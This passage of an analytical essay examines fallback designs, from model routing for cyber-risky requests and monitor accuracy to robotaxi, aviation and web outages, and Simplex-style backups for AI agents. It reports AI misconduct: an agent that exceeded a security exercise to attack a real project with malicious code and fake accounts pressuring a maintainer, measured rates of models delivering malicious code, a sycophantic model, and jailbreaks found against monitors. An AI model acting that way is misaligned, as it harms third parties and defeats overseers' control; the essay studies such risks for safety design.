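OpenAI had introduced a similar system four months earlier. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026), warned that requests with elevated cybersecurity risk might go from that specialised programming model to the more general GPT-5.2. The scores in the announcement roughly indicate how much capability the switch removed.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
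|---|---|---|
| Software problems (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| Cybersecurity puzzles (Capture the Flag) | 77.6% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.2 was almost as good as GPT-5.3-Codex at fixing software, which is good for users flagged by mistake. But it could still solve two thirds of the cybersecurity puzzles, and the switch reduced performance more on command-line work than on cybersecurity. The puzzles test isolated skills, however, and OpenAI was more worried about long attacks that a model could run reliably from start to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to pass the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, one of which simulates an attack on a whole network. OpenAI was therefore sending risky requests to a model that had not reached the level of skill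 that made the safeguards necessary.

OpenAI's monitor works in two stages. A fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower model then reasons about whether the request or reply is high-risk. The company tested this second stage on deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had missed.

| What the monitor read | High-risk examples caught | Flags that were correct |
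|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's replies | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the flagged replies in these examples were not high-risk. OpenAI, like Anthropic, chose to accept false alarms to catch more real dangers. The share of false alarms could be lower or higher in daily use, because ordinary requests are easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer.

Anthropic's wider margin may have made its safeguards harder to defeat. Testers working for OpenAI found six universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful requests, in 1,375 hours, while Anthropic's public bounty programme found none in over 1,000 hours. The comparison is rough because the two groups of testers had different instructions. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's monitor in about ten hours, and made progress towards one against Fable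 5 in a brief first test.

OpenAI launched a programme for verified security professionals in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It acknowledged that its safeguards might affect their legitimate work while it adjusted the safeguards. It pointed out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing the code or planning to attack it.

The problem reached other users within a week, and at first they got no notice. On 12 February, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The program's logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. The same thread includes a report that the switching returned after a user had verified their identity. A bug had reportedly caused OpenAI to flag people who had done nothing suspicious. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*,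 a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a user quoted the company's plan to notify people when it was rerouting them. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still advised users who suspected a mistake to run a test command and check which model replied.

These complaints show that false alarms happened, but not how often, since people who received the model they asked for had no reason to post. Because the switch was silent, the subscriber spent time investigating what looked like a technical fault, and a less experienced user might have concluded that the new model was no good.

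OpenAI also keeps a tally of suspicious activity for each account. This can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows, but a false alarm can then affect the user's unrelated work. With GPT-5.6, a later family of models, a series of flagged requests could lead to extra safety checks on everything the account sent to the two stronger models, Sol and Terra. The checks ended after a period without new suspicious activity.

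These checks made answers slower, so OpenAI sometimes offered a button that repeated the request on Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not need them. The model switched only if the user pressed the button. Users could take the weaker answer to an urgent but simple question and wait for the stronger model on a difficult one. This response is milder than Fable 5's because the stronger model still answers if the check finds no problem, but it requires a slower, more careful monitor and users who can wait.

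A switch made for safety can also go to a more capable model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. A careless reply can harm a person in distress, so the backup should be better than the primary at handling the conversation. Many users objected because they had chosen GPT-4o for its manner, and ChatGPT replaced it for individual messages without a prominent notice. A more capable backup can still be worse for users if it lacks the quality that made them choose the primary.

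### Withdrawing a whole model

Routing individual requests helps only if the classifier can tell which ones are a problem. An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when their ideas were bad or dangerous. This fault could appear in any conversation, so OpenAI could not avoid it by diverting one category of request.

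OpenAI first tried to correct the behaviour by changing the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The evidence of a problem came largely from people. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good before the release, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A safety classifier can react to a request in seconds, but here the first response took days, and everyone who used the updated model in the meantime was exposed to the fault. The previous version had an advantage as a backup because millions of people had just been using it.

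On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the report from Amazon's researchers. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Opus 4.8, which had been handling flagged requests in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, remained available and became the best Claude model that most customers could use for any request.

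Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. The report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got from the backup model. The comparison is sensible because the system is designed to give flagged users access to Opus 4.8 anyway. But it relies on Anthropic's own tests of the cases in one report, and a way past a classifier can turn out to work on more dangerous requests than those first tried.

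The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter cybersecurity classifier, after a 19-day absence. An ordinary Fable 5 fallback ends when the user picks the model again or sticky routing expires, but this one ended only after the government had tested the new safeguards and agreed to the return.

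## How the fallback itself fails

Opus 4.8 could replace Fable 5 overnight because customers were already using it every day. Most backups are used much less often, and some have done more harm than the faults that triggered them.

### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

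Pulling over was a fallback manoeuvre, designed to get a car out of traffic after a collision. The software chose between pulling over and staying put according to what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe it seemed. An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), traces the decision to pull over to two errors. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, which called for pulling over, instead of a frontal one, which called for an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Avoiding either error would probably have kept the car where it was.

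| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane; braking now would avoid hitting her |
| −0.25 | The car sends its first braking command |
| 0 | The car hits her, and the software records a side collision |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| By 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a second fallback |
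| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software had also stopped identifying the object as a person. This made no difference, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person. That cautious assumption did not cover the object's location.

The second fallback belonged to a separate scheme, which ranked equipment faults by how well the car could still drive.

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
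|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs servicing but drives normally | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Has a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Drives less well | Pull over |
| 4 | Has lost part of its main driving system | Slow gradually and steer away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Has lost its main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

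This scheme does not cover a car that is working perfectly but has a person underneath it. It helped only because the pedestrian's body stopped one wheel from turning in step with the others, which looked like a fault in the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel check worked without identifying the cause of the problem, which the collision response had to get right.

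Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects most to how soon the car moved again. It set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, and the remote staff connected a few seconds later, when it was already pulling over. A short wait would have let them see what had happened. Koopman also argues that a car should know where every nearby pedestrian is, including underneath it, before it moves. The designers may have wanted the car to clear the road quickly because earlier Cruise cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

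Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Collisions this rare are hard to find or rule out by road testing. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below that range. Cruise's update was never tested over that distance, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the American road-safety regulator closed its investigation, records that Cruise had ceased operations.

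### Too many requests at once

Waiting for a person to check works only if someone is free. In a different situation, on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis waited for people who could not keep up.

A power cut that day affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and stays stopped until it gets an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

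According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that drove in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. The total overstates the effect of the backlog because it includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes.

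A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually get eight. If requests rise to twelve a minute, the queue grows by two a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 11 minutes. Even if requests then fall to six a minute, the staff need almost half an hour to clear the queue.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

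Emergency workers can call a hotline to get a stranded car moved, but it failed too. City dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its answers to both the cars and the hotline. The cars had also begun to block one another. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

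Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo gave a consistent explanation, saying that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. It has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often.

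The second change makes the fallback less conservative. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to go, and neither of Waymo's accounts gives that figure. Treating a dark junction as a four-way stop may also not be enough, because police often direct traffic by hand during a power cut. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly because its cars had trouble at junctions controlled by people.

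California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, and that local officials may electronically order driverless cars out of an area. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Smith would go further and redefine a minimal risk condition so that a car could not meet it simply by stopping in a lane of moving traffic.

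Amazon's website failed in a similar way around 2001. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, describes a new feature that showed the shipping speed of every product on a page. The supply-chain database that supplied the figures could not handle that many queries, so each web server stored recent answers in a local cache. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every server queried the database, which locked up. The servers were stuck waiting for it, so no pages loaded. Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped too, because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

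A hypothetical example shows why the design looked sound for so long. Suppose 100 servers each need 1,000 shipping speeds a second, and their caches supply 99% of them. The database then gets 1,000 queries a second and can handle 5,000. If one cache fails, the load rises to 1,990, so an engineer who tested the fallback by switching off one cache would have seen it work. Four failures raise the load to 4,960, and a fifth overloads the database. If all 100 caches failed, it would get 100,000 queries a second.

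The rule for setting thresholds works here if the operator applies it to the whole system. Switching makes sense when one cache is broken, because the backup is unlikely to fail. If all the caches are broken, the backup will almost certainly fail and take down the whole shop, when the alternative was to lose one line of text on each page. A limit on how many servers could query the database at once would have allowed the first switch and prevented the outage, and the remaining servers could have shown their pages without shipping speeds.

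### Handing over to a surprised crew

On Air France flight 447, the automatic systems responded to the fault as designed, and the trouble began when they handed control to the crew. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, found that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing.

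The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight-control computers rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to alternate law. Alternate law is simpler for the computers, but it gave the crew a harder job than the autopilot had been doing. They had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, without reliable speed readings or the protection that normally prevents a stall.

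| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to the two copilots |
| 2:10:05 | The speed readings become wrong, and the autopilot disconnects |
| About 2:11:35 | The captain returns; the aircraft is already in a stall |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, and everyone on board dies |

BEA attributes the accident to a chain of events. The pilot at the controls made inputs that destabilised the flight path, and the other copilot noticed the deviation late. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but did not connect it with what they were seeing. They did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, or later that it had stalled, so they never took the actions that could have saved it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

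The aircraft did not need urgent correction when the autopilot disconnected. The loss of speed data was temporary, and the flight path became unstable because of what the pilot did next. More time would therefore have helped only if the crew had used it to work out what was wrong. The copilots had to start from an alarm and conflicting instruments, whereas a backup controller in a Simplex design starts with a known state and a rule for handling it.

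The BEA made 41 recommendations, including several on pilot training, more realistic simulators and cockpit design. Training improves the human backup, and Airbus's later backup airspeed, described earlier, makes the handover less necessary. Better probes would have prevented the emergency. AVweb reports that the authorities already knew about the icing problem but had not made replacing the probes compulsory.

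### Backups that nobody uses

The copilots had not trained for manual flight at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The autopilot normally flies at that altitude, so ordinary work gave them little chance to acquire or keep the skill. An organisation's emergency plans can also fail for lack of practice. Cruise had a playbook for serious crashes, but its staff abandoned it on the night of the crash as "too manually intensive". They first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. A bystander called the emergency services. Koopman argues that people can follow such a plan under pressure only if they practise it regularly, and finds no mention of practice in the investigators' reports.

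Unused software stays the same while the systems around it change. Gabrielson warns that a fault in a fallback can stay hidden for years, until an unlikely combination of events makes the code run. By then, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works.

The public evidence on disuse consists mostly of cases like these, not measured failure rates, but a standard reliability calculation shows how much regular testing could matter. Suppose that changes elsewhere break an unused backup at random, λ times a year on average, and that engineers test it every T years and repair whatever they find. The chance that it is broken at a random moment is

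1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

which is close to λT/2 when tests are frequent. The table assumes one breakage every two years, so λ is 0.5.

| Time between tests | Chance that the backup is broken |
|---|---|
| Five years | 63% |
| One year | 21% |
| One month | 2% |
| One week | 0.5% |

The calculation assumes that each test finds every fault. A test with one broken cache would not have found Amazon's.

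A backup can also run without errors but be out of date. Waymo's confirmation requests were in regular use, but they suited a smaller fleet. Similarly, the lender's old scorecard might score every applicant on the day the learned model fails, but with weights that reflect how people borrowed ten years ago. A test that only checks whether the scorecard runs would miss this. The lender would have to score a sample of recent borrowers and compare the scores with what they repaid.

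### Gabrielson's case against fallback

Gabrielson concludes from cases like the 2001 outage that engineers should almost never use fallback. His example is a program that requests memory and gets none. He would usually let the program crash rather than add a second method that finds slower memory on a disk. The request probably failed because the whole machine is running out of memory, which is hard to reproduce in a test, and the second method can fail too. Even if it works, the customer's program is now slow, and the extra disk use may slow down other programs.

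He also asks why the program doesn't always use the second method if it is more dependable. There must be some drawback, and an emergency seems a bad time to accept it. These problems get worse in a service that runs on many machines, because there are more combinations of failures to test and more systems that a bad fallback can damage.

Amazon prefers several alternatives to fallback, but they deal with a primary system that is unavailable and work less well for one that is running but can't be trusted.

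| Alternative | Amazon's example | If the primary is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Make the primary more reliable | Choose a database with higher availability | Helps, but nobody can fully verify the result |
| Return an error and let the caller handle it | The customer's software tries again | Works if the monitor spots the problem and the caller can wait |
| Send data before anyone needs it | Servers receive login credentials that stay valid for hours | Works for plans that someone can prepare and check beforehand |
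| Run both mechanisms all the time | The service picks one of their two answers at random | Keeps the backup in practice, but still uses the primary's answers |
| Always send duplicate requests | A database read needs answers from two servers out of three | Fails if the copies share the flaw |

Some systems described earlier already use these ideas. By default, Anthropic's API returns a refusal and lets the developer handle it, and the dental app sent out its schedules before anyone needed them.

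A server outage and an untrustworthy model differ mainly in how the failure is detected. A server that is down returns an error or nothing at all, which signals the caller to retry. An untrustworthy model returns an answer that may look perfectly good, in which case there is no visible error to trigger a crash. Retrying gives the same model another chance to make the same mistake.

Gabrielson's question about using the backup all the time also has a better answer here, because the lender's scorecard was worse than the learned model on an ordinary day but could be better in a slump. Whether to switch depends on which system is harmed more by the condition that triggered the alarm. At Amazon, the simultaneous failure of the caches meant the database would soon receive more queries than it could handle, so the alarm was a reason not to switch. In fog, a backup that does not use the camera becomes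 a better choice than a camera-based controller. The operator has to make this comparison for each kind of alarm.

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic pull-up, is a good counterexample to a general rule against fallback. It rarely acts on any one flight, yet it has saved unconscious pilots, and none of Amazon's alternatives would have helped them. It has two advantages that the 2001 fallback lacked: engineers can test the manoeuvre thoroughly, and one aircraft pulling up does not overload the others. Gabrielson's objections are strongest where many units share one backup, the failure is hard to reproduce and the service can simply stop. Under those conditions, they also apply when the primary system is untrustworthy, as Waymo's backlog showed.

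An operator who makes switching easy should also remember that an adversary may provoke a switch on purpose, to face a weaker system.

Gabrielson accepts that some systems need a fallback. In those cases, Amazon runs the fallback as often as possible in production, so that it becomes as reliable and predictable as the normal mode. An operator could do the same with a backup model by sending it a small random share of ordinary cases. If the backup costs 5 more per case, as in the threshold example, sending it 1% of cases raises the average cost per case by 0.05.

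Using the backup on ordinary cases confirms that it runs and that its data is current, but doesn't test how it handles the cases that set off alarms, a half-finished task, or all the work arriving at once. These situations require drills, in which the operator deliberately triggers the alarm and watches the whole handover, including the people involved. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require something similar of robotaxi companies. It wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises with the city, including on-road exercises when the city requests them.

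## Whether the pattern works for frontier agents

A frontier agent can spend hours on one task, running commands, editing files, sending messages and starting helpers. Nobody can fully verify such an agent, and Simplex was designed to contain components like that. But the Simplex guarantee requires limits that someone can write down, a backup that can take over from every state the agent may reach, and a switch that the agent cannot influence. Operators who use a weaker model as the backup also assume that it can do the job and is safer than the agent. All these conditions are harder to meet for agents than for aircraft or cars.

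### Writing down what is safe

A car's limits are distances and speeds. For an agent told to improve a shop's billing system, the limits would have to rule out deleting invoices, leaking addresses, introducing an error that surfaces only at the end of the tax year, and much else. If the limits omit a harm, the agent can cause it without leaving the admissible states.

The best reply is that the operator does not have to describe the whole world, only what the agent may do with its tools. An airline's customer-service agent changes things through a small set of tools, such as those that cancel a reservation or pay a refund, and the airline already has rules for both. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, turn such rules into formulas about the sequence of tool calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not flown any part of it:

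for every cancellation c, there is an earlier flight check c′ with c′.reservation = c.reservation and c′.result = "none flown"

Another formula requires the amount of a refund to come from data that the reservation lookup returned, so the agent cannot invent a figure.

Before it uses any tool, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language, and an automatic verifier checks every path through it. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that looks up the reservation, cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and otherwise declines, because the plan never checks whether any flights have already been flown. The agent can revise the plan up to eight times. If the verifier still can't prove that the plan follows every rule, the agent goes ahead with the best version it has. During the work, a monitor tests each proposed tool call against the formulas and blocks any call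 that would break one. The agent then looks for another way forward in the remaining steps of its plan. The plan thus serves partly as a backup, like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, although the same model carries it out.

The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four.

| Tasks | Completed without safeguards | Completed without safeguards, no rule broken | Completed with Soteria, no rule broken |
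|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Long computer tasks (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No model broke a rule under Soteria, which is to be expected because the monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, and the researchers counted violations against the same formulas. While auditing the results, they corrected some formulas and added missing ones. The airline's rules came to 24 formulas, which took a few hours to draft with a language model and check by hand. The agent can still break any rule that is missing from the set.

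The higher success rates are stronger evidence, since safeguards usually reduce performance somewhat. Three rival systems can block a bad call but offer no checked way around it. Under them, Opus 4.6's success rate stayed about the same on the airline tasks and fell elsewhere. A plan can also enforce duties that a monitor alone cannot, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a forbidden write, but it cannot make the agent return later to check the file.

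On the 43 long tasks, which involved a command line, files and documents, Opus 4.6 finished 13 on its own and 8 with Soteria, though it broke a rule in 8 of the 13 it finished alone. These tasks are closer to the open-ended work people give to frontier agents, and tool rules are also weaker for such work. A command line can run almost any program, so a formula about the order of calls captures little of what a command will do. Such a formula also can't determine whether a message to a customer is misleading.

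In some technical fields, a simulator can judge an action that no list of rules anticipates. GURU, which Grosvenor and colleagues built at the company MSBAI, checks actions this way, and they describe it as Simplex applied across a hierarchy of agents. With GURU, the share of airflow simulations that reached a usable solution on unfamiliar aircraft shapes rose from under 1% to 74%, in 100 single attempts. This is good evidence that the system can run an engineering workflow, but it doesn't measure accidents avoided. The company has only outlined how the design would work for reactor control, where safety matters most.

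Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can be enough, because the facts it needs become available at different times. Their example is a care home robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. A check before it sets off can confirm that the plan respects residents' rest periods. The robot may discover only later that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. Software can limit the robot's speed and the force of its arm around a resident only while the robot is moving.

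They propose a separate layer of checks for each stage. If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each layer has a 99% chance of holding, the bound is 97%, which allows up to 30 failures in 1,000 tasks. Shared faults are less of a problem here than between a primary and its backup. The system counts as safe only if every layer holds, so a task on which all three layers fail still counts as one failure. But the architecture has not been tested in experiments, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to estimate the probabilities for a language-model agent. Each step depends on the steps before it, which violates the usual statistical assumptions, and operators would have to repeat the measurements after each model update.

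### Taking over in the middle of a task

An agent's backup takes over whatever the agent has left half finished, whereas the backup in a Simplex design starts from a state that engineers have already checked.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's 10 million orders to a new database in 1,000 batches. For each batch, it copies the orders, compares the totals and deletes the originals. The monitor raises an alarm after the agent has copied batch 601 but before it has deleted that batch's originals. The new database holds 6.01 million orders and the old one 4 million, with 10,000 in both. The table shows what four kinds of backup could do.

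| Backup | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Continues the migration | It copies batch 601 again, and 10,000 customers appear to have ordered twice |
| Pause | Leaves both databases as they are | The website reads one database and cannot find the orders in the other |
| Undo | Restores the copy saved before the migration | The shop loses every order placed since then |
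| Person | Reads the log and decides what to do | The shop is effectively paused for as long as this takes |

If the shop takes 200 orders a minute and the migration has run for three hours, undoing the migration would lose 36,000 orders unless the shop has another record of them. No backup in the table is clearly safe, and a more capable backup would still have to work out what state the databases are in.

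The operator could have avoided this by changing the order of the steps. In the safer order, the agent copies everything first, while the shop writes new orders to both databases, and deletes the old database only after a full comparison. Because the old database stays complete until then, pausing only delays the migration, undoing it means discarding the new copy, and a weaker model or a person can start from a database that is known to be good. The final deletion is the only step that cannot be reversed, and the operator can require a person's approval for it. This approach needs storage for two full copies and makes the migration slower.

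This applies the Simplex rule to an agent, since the operator allows a step only if a backup could still take over afterwards. A monitor like Soteria's could enforce part of it, because "no deletion before a full comparison" has the same form as the airline's rule about flown flights. But someone has to know which steps are irreversible. An engineer can calculate a car's stopping distance, but an agent's operator has to rely on knowledge of the task's domain, such as databases or payments. Some useful actions, such as sending an email or paying a supplier, cannot be made reversible.

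A pause works best when nobody depends on the unfinished work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI used these failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. OpenAI could accept a pause because only some of its own staff were using the model.

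The backup also needs a record of what has happened so far. When a classifier on Anthropic's API interrupts a reply that the user is already reading, the backup gets the text written so far, but not the private reasoning or the tool calls in that reply. Before the next turn, the developer must remove the interrupted model's reasoning and any calls to the developer's own tools from the record. Calls to tools that run on Anthropic's servers stay only if they have a result.

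In the migration, the interrupted reply might contain the sentence "Batch 601 matches, so I am deleting the originals", followed by the call that deletes them. The backup sees the sentence but not the call. The originals are gone if the developer's software ran the call as soon as it arrived, but they are still there if the software waited for the reply to finish. The conversation is the same in both cases, so the backup has to check the databases before doing anything else.

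When a model is removed from a task, it makes sense to drop any calls that have not been carried out. But the agent's reasons are also lost, since most backups cannot read another model's private reasoning. The handover would be much easier if the agent kept a plain log of completed steps outside the conversation.

On large tasks, the main agent may use its tools to start subagents, which are further copies of a model. Anthropic's fallback setting does not cover them. If ten subagents are copying batches of orders and only the main agent has a fallback, a refusal can leave one subagent's share uncopied. Anthropic advises developers to set a fallback for every subagent, background process and piece of retry code. It also points out that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so error monitoring will not detect it. Developers should instead count refusals and backup answers, and investigate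 when the numbers differ.

The API checks in advance that every backup model the developer has named supports the features a request uses. This test is much weaker than the one Simplex requires, because a model can accept a request and still be unable to finish the work. If the backup model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal, so an alarm that stops many agents at once could leave most of them without a backup.

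The closest thing to an experiment on mid-task handover comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and attacked a real open-source project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the agent's work up to just before it submitted the code. They then had Mythos 5 and six other models continue from versions of that summary, with every tool simulated.

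Every model of the seven except Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack, even in versions where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm a real person. The six included Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which almost never carried out such an attack in a separate set of simulated scenarios. The two tests differ in several ways, and neither was designed to study fallback, but the result suggests that a model that would rarely start an attack may continue one it inherits.

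The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. These additions changed Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer, but it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

The right handover therefore depends on why the operator lost trust. After a server failure, the backup should receive as full a record as possible. If the operator suspects misconduct, it is probably safer to give the backup the original task, a fresh look at the current state and a list of things to stop doing, even though this discards some good work. As with the lender's doubled approvals, the alarm may not show whether the cause was a failure or misconduct.

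### Whether a weaker model is adequate and safer

How much capability is lost in a switch depends on the task, as the benchmark scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 showed. The Soteria experiments also compare Opus 4.6 with the smaller and slightly older Haiku 4.5, both without safeguards.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Airline tasks with no rule broken | 58.0% | 82.0% |
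| Retail tasks completed | 38.6% | 53.5% |
| Retail tasks with no rule broken | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Long computer tasks completed | 16.3% | 30.2% |
| Long computer tasks with no rule broken | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Haiku completed nearly as many airline tasks as Opus but only about half as many of the long ones (7 against 13). These counts are too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but a loss that grows with task length would be a serious problem for agents. A weaker model makes more mistakes per step, and a long task has more steps.

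The weaker model broke the rules in far more of the airline tasks than the stronger model did, and in about as many of the others. These were mostly procedural rules, such as making a required check first, which a less capable model is more likely to miss. The weaker model may be less able to carry out a sophisticated attack, but that does not make it more reliable at following procedures.

Adding a checked plan to Haiku improved results more than switching to Opus would have. With Soteria, Haiku completed 70.0% of the airline tasks and 56.1% of the retail tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 52.0% and 46.5% for Opus without safeguards. On the long tasks, Haiku reached only 9.3% even with Soteria. An operator with a well-defined set of procedures could therefore get a useful backup from a cheap model and a good plan, but this approach looks much less promising for open-ended work.

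Older models might still behave better in the way that matters most when an operator suspects an agent's aims. AISI's larger test offers some evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They turned off the safety classifiers that normally limit such work.

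| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
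| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

A model's age does not predict how often it attacks on this test. Among the Claude models, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the older Opus 4.8, and the models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than either. Among OpenAI's models, each new model attacked more often than the one before it. Falling back from Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra to an older model would have reduced the risk on this test, but falling back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 would have increased it.

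Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8 as the backup for cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5 can still be right, because the danger in those requests comes from the user. But a backup that suits dangerous requests may be wrong for an agent that has exceeded its instructions.

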